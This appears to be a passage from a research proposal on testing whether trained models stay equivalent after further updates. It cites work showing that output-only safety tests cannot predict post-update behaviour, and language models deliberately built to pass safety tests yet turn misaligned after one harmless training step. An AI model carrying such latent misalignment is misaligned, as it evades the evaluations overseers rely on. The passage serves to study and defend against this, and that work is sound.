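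More generally, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests that look only at a model's answers, however many there are, can't guarantee how it will behave after an update, because different weights can produce the same output but different gradients. Take a model whose output is a × b, with a target of 2 and a loss of ½(ab − 2)². The output is 1 both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01, the output is 1.02 in the first case and 2.00 in the second.

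Bakman and colleagues also produced language models that passed standard safety tests but became misaligned after a single training step on harmless data. They built these models deliberately, so we can infer little from them about how often ordinary training, condensed or not, creates such a weakness by accident, and that frequency has to be measured.

The experiment therefore needs a final stage, in which the laboratory gives every model from every arm the same further update, with the same data in the same order, and tests it again. Each model should keep its own optimizer state, because a real stream of updates would continue from it. Repeating this stage on a second copy of each model with a fresh optimizer would show whether any divergence comes from the weights or from the optimizer state.

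One five-hour cycle is probably too short for this test. In Lu and colleagues' main experiment, the gap developed over 469 steps of DPO. It was only 2.3 points with a smaller set of preferences and about 160 steps. Several weeks of ordinary updates would be a better test. The laboratory could also train two short branches from the same saved models, one with a burst of bad feedback and one with safety training, to check for the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found.

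This stage should first use data from a fixed log. A second version with simulated users can then show how much live feedback amplifies any difference between the models.

The equivalence test then covers the scores both before and after the update, with a tolerance chosen in advance for each. If an arm passes only on the scores before the update, its models can still be useful for studying what the deployed model was like on that date, but they aren't a suitable starting point for simulating the following months.
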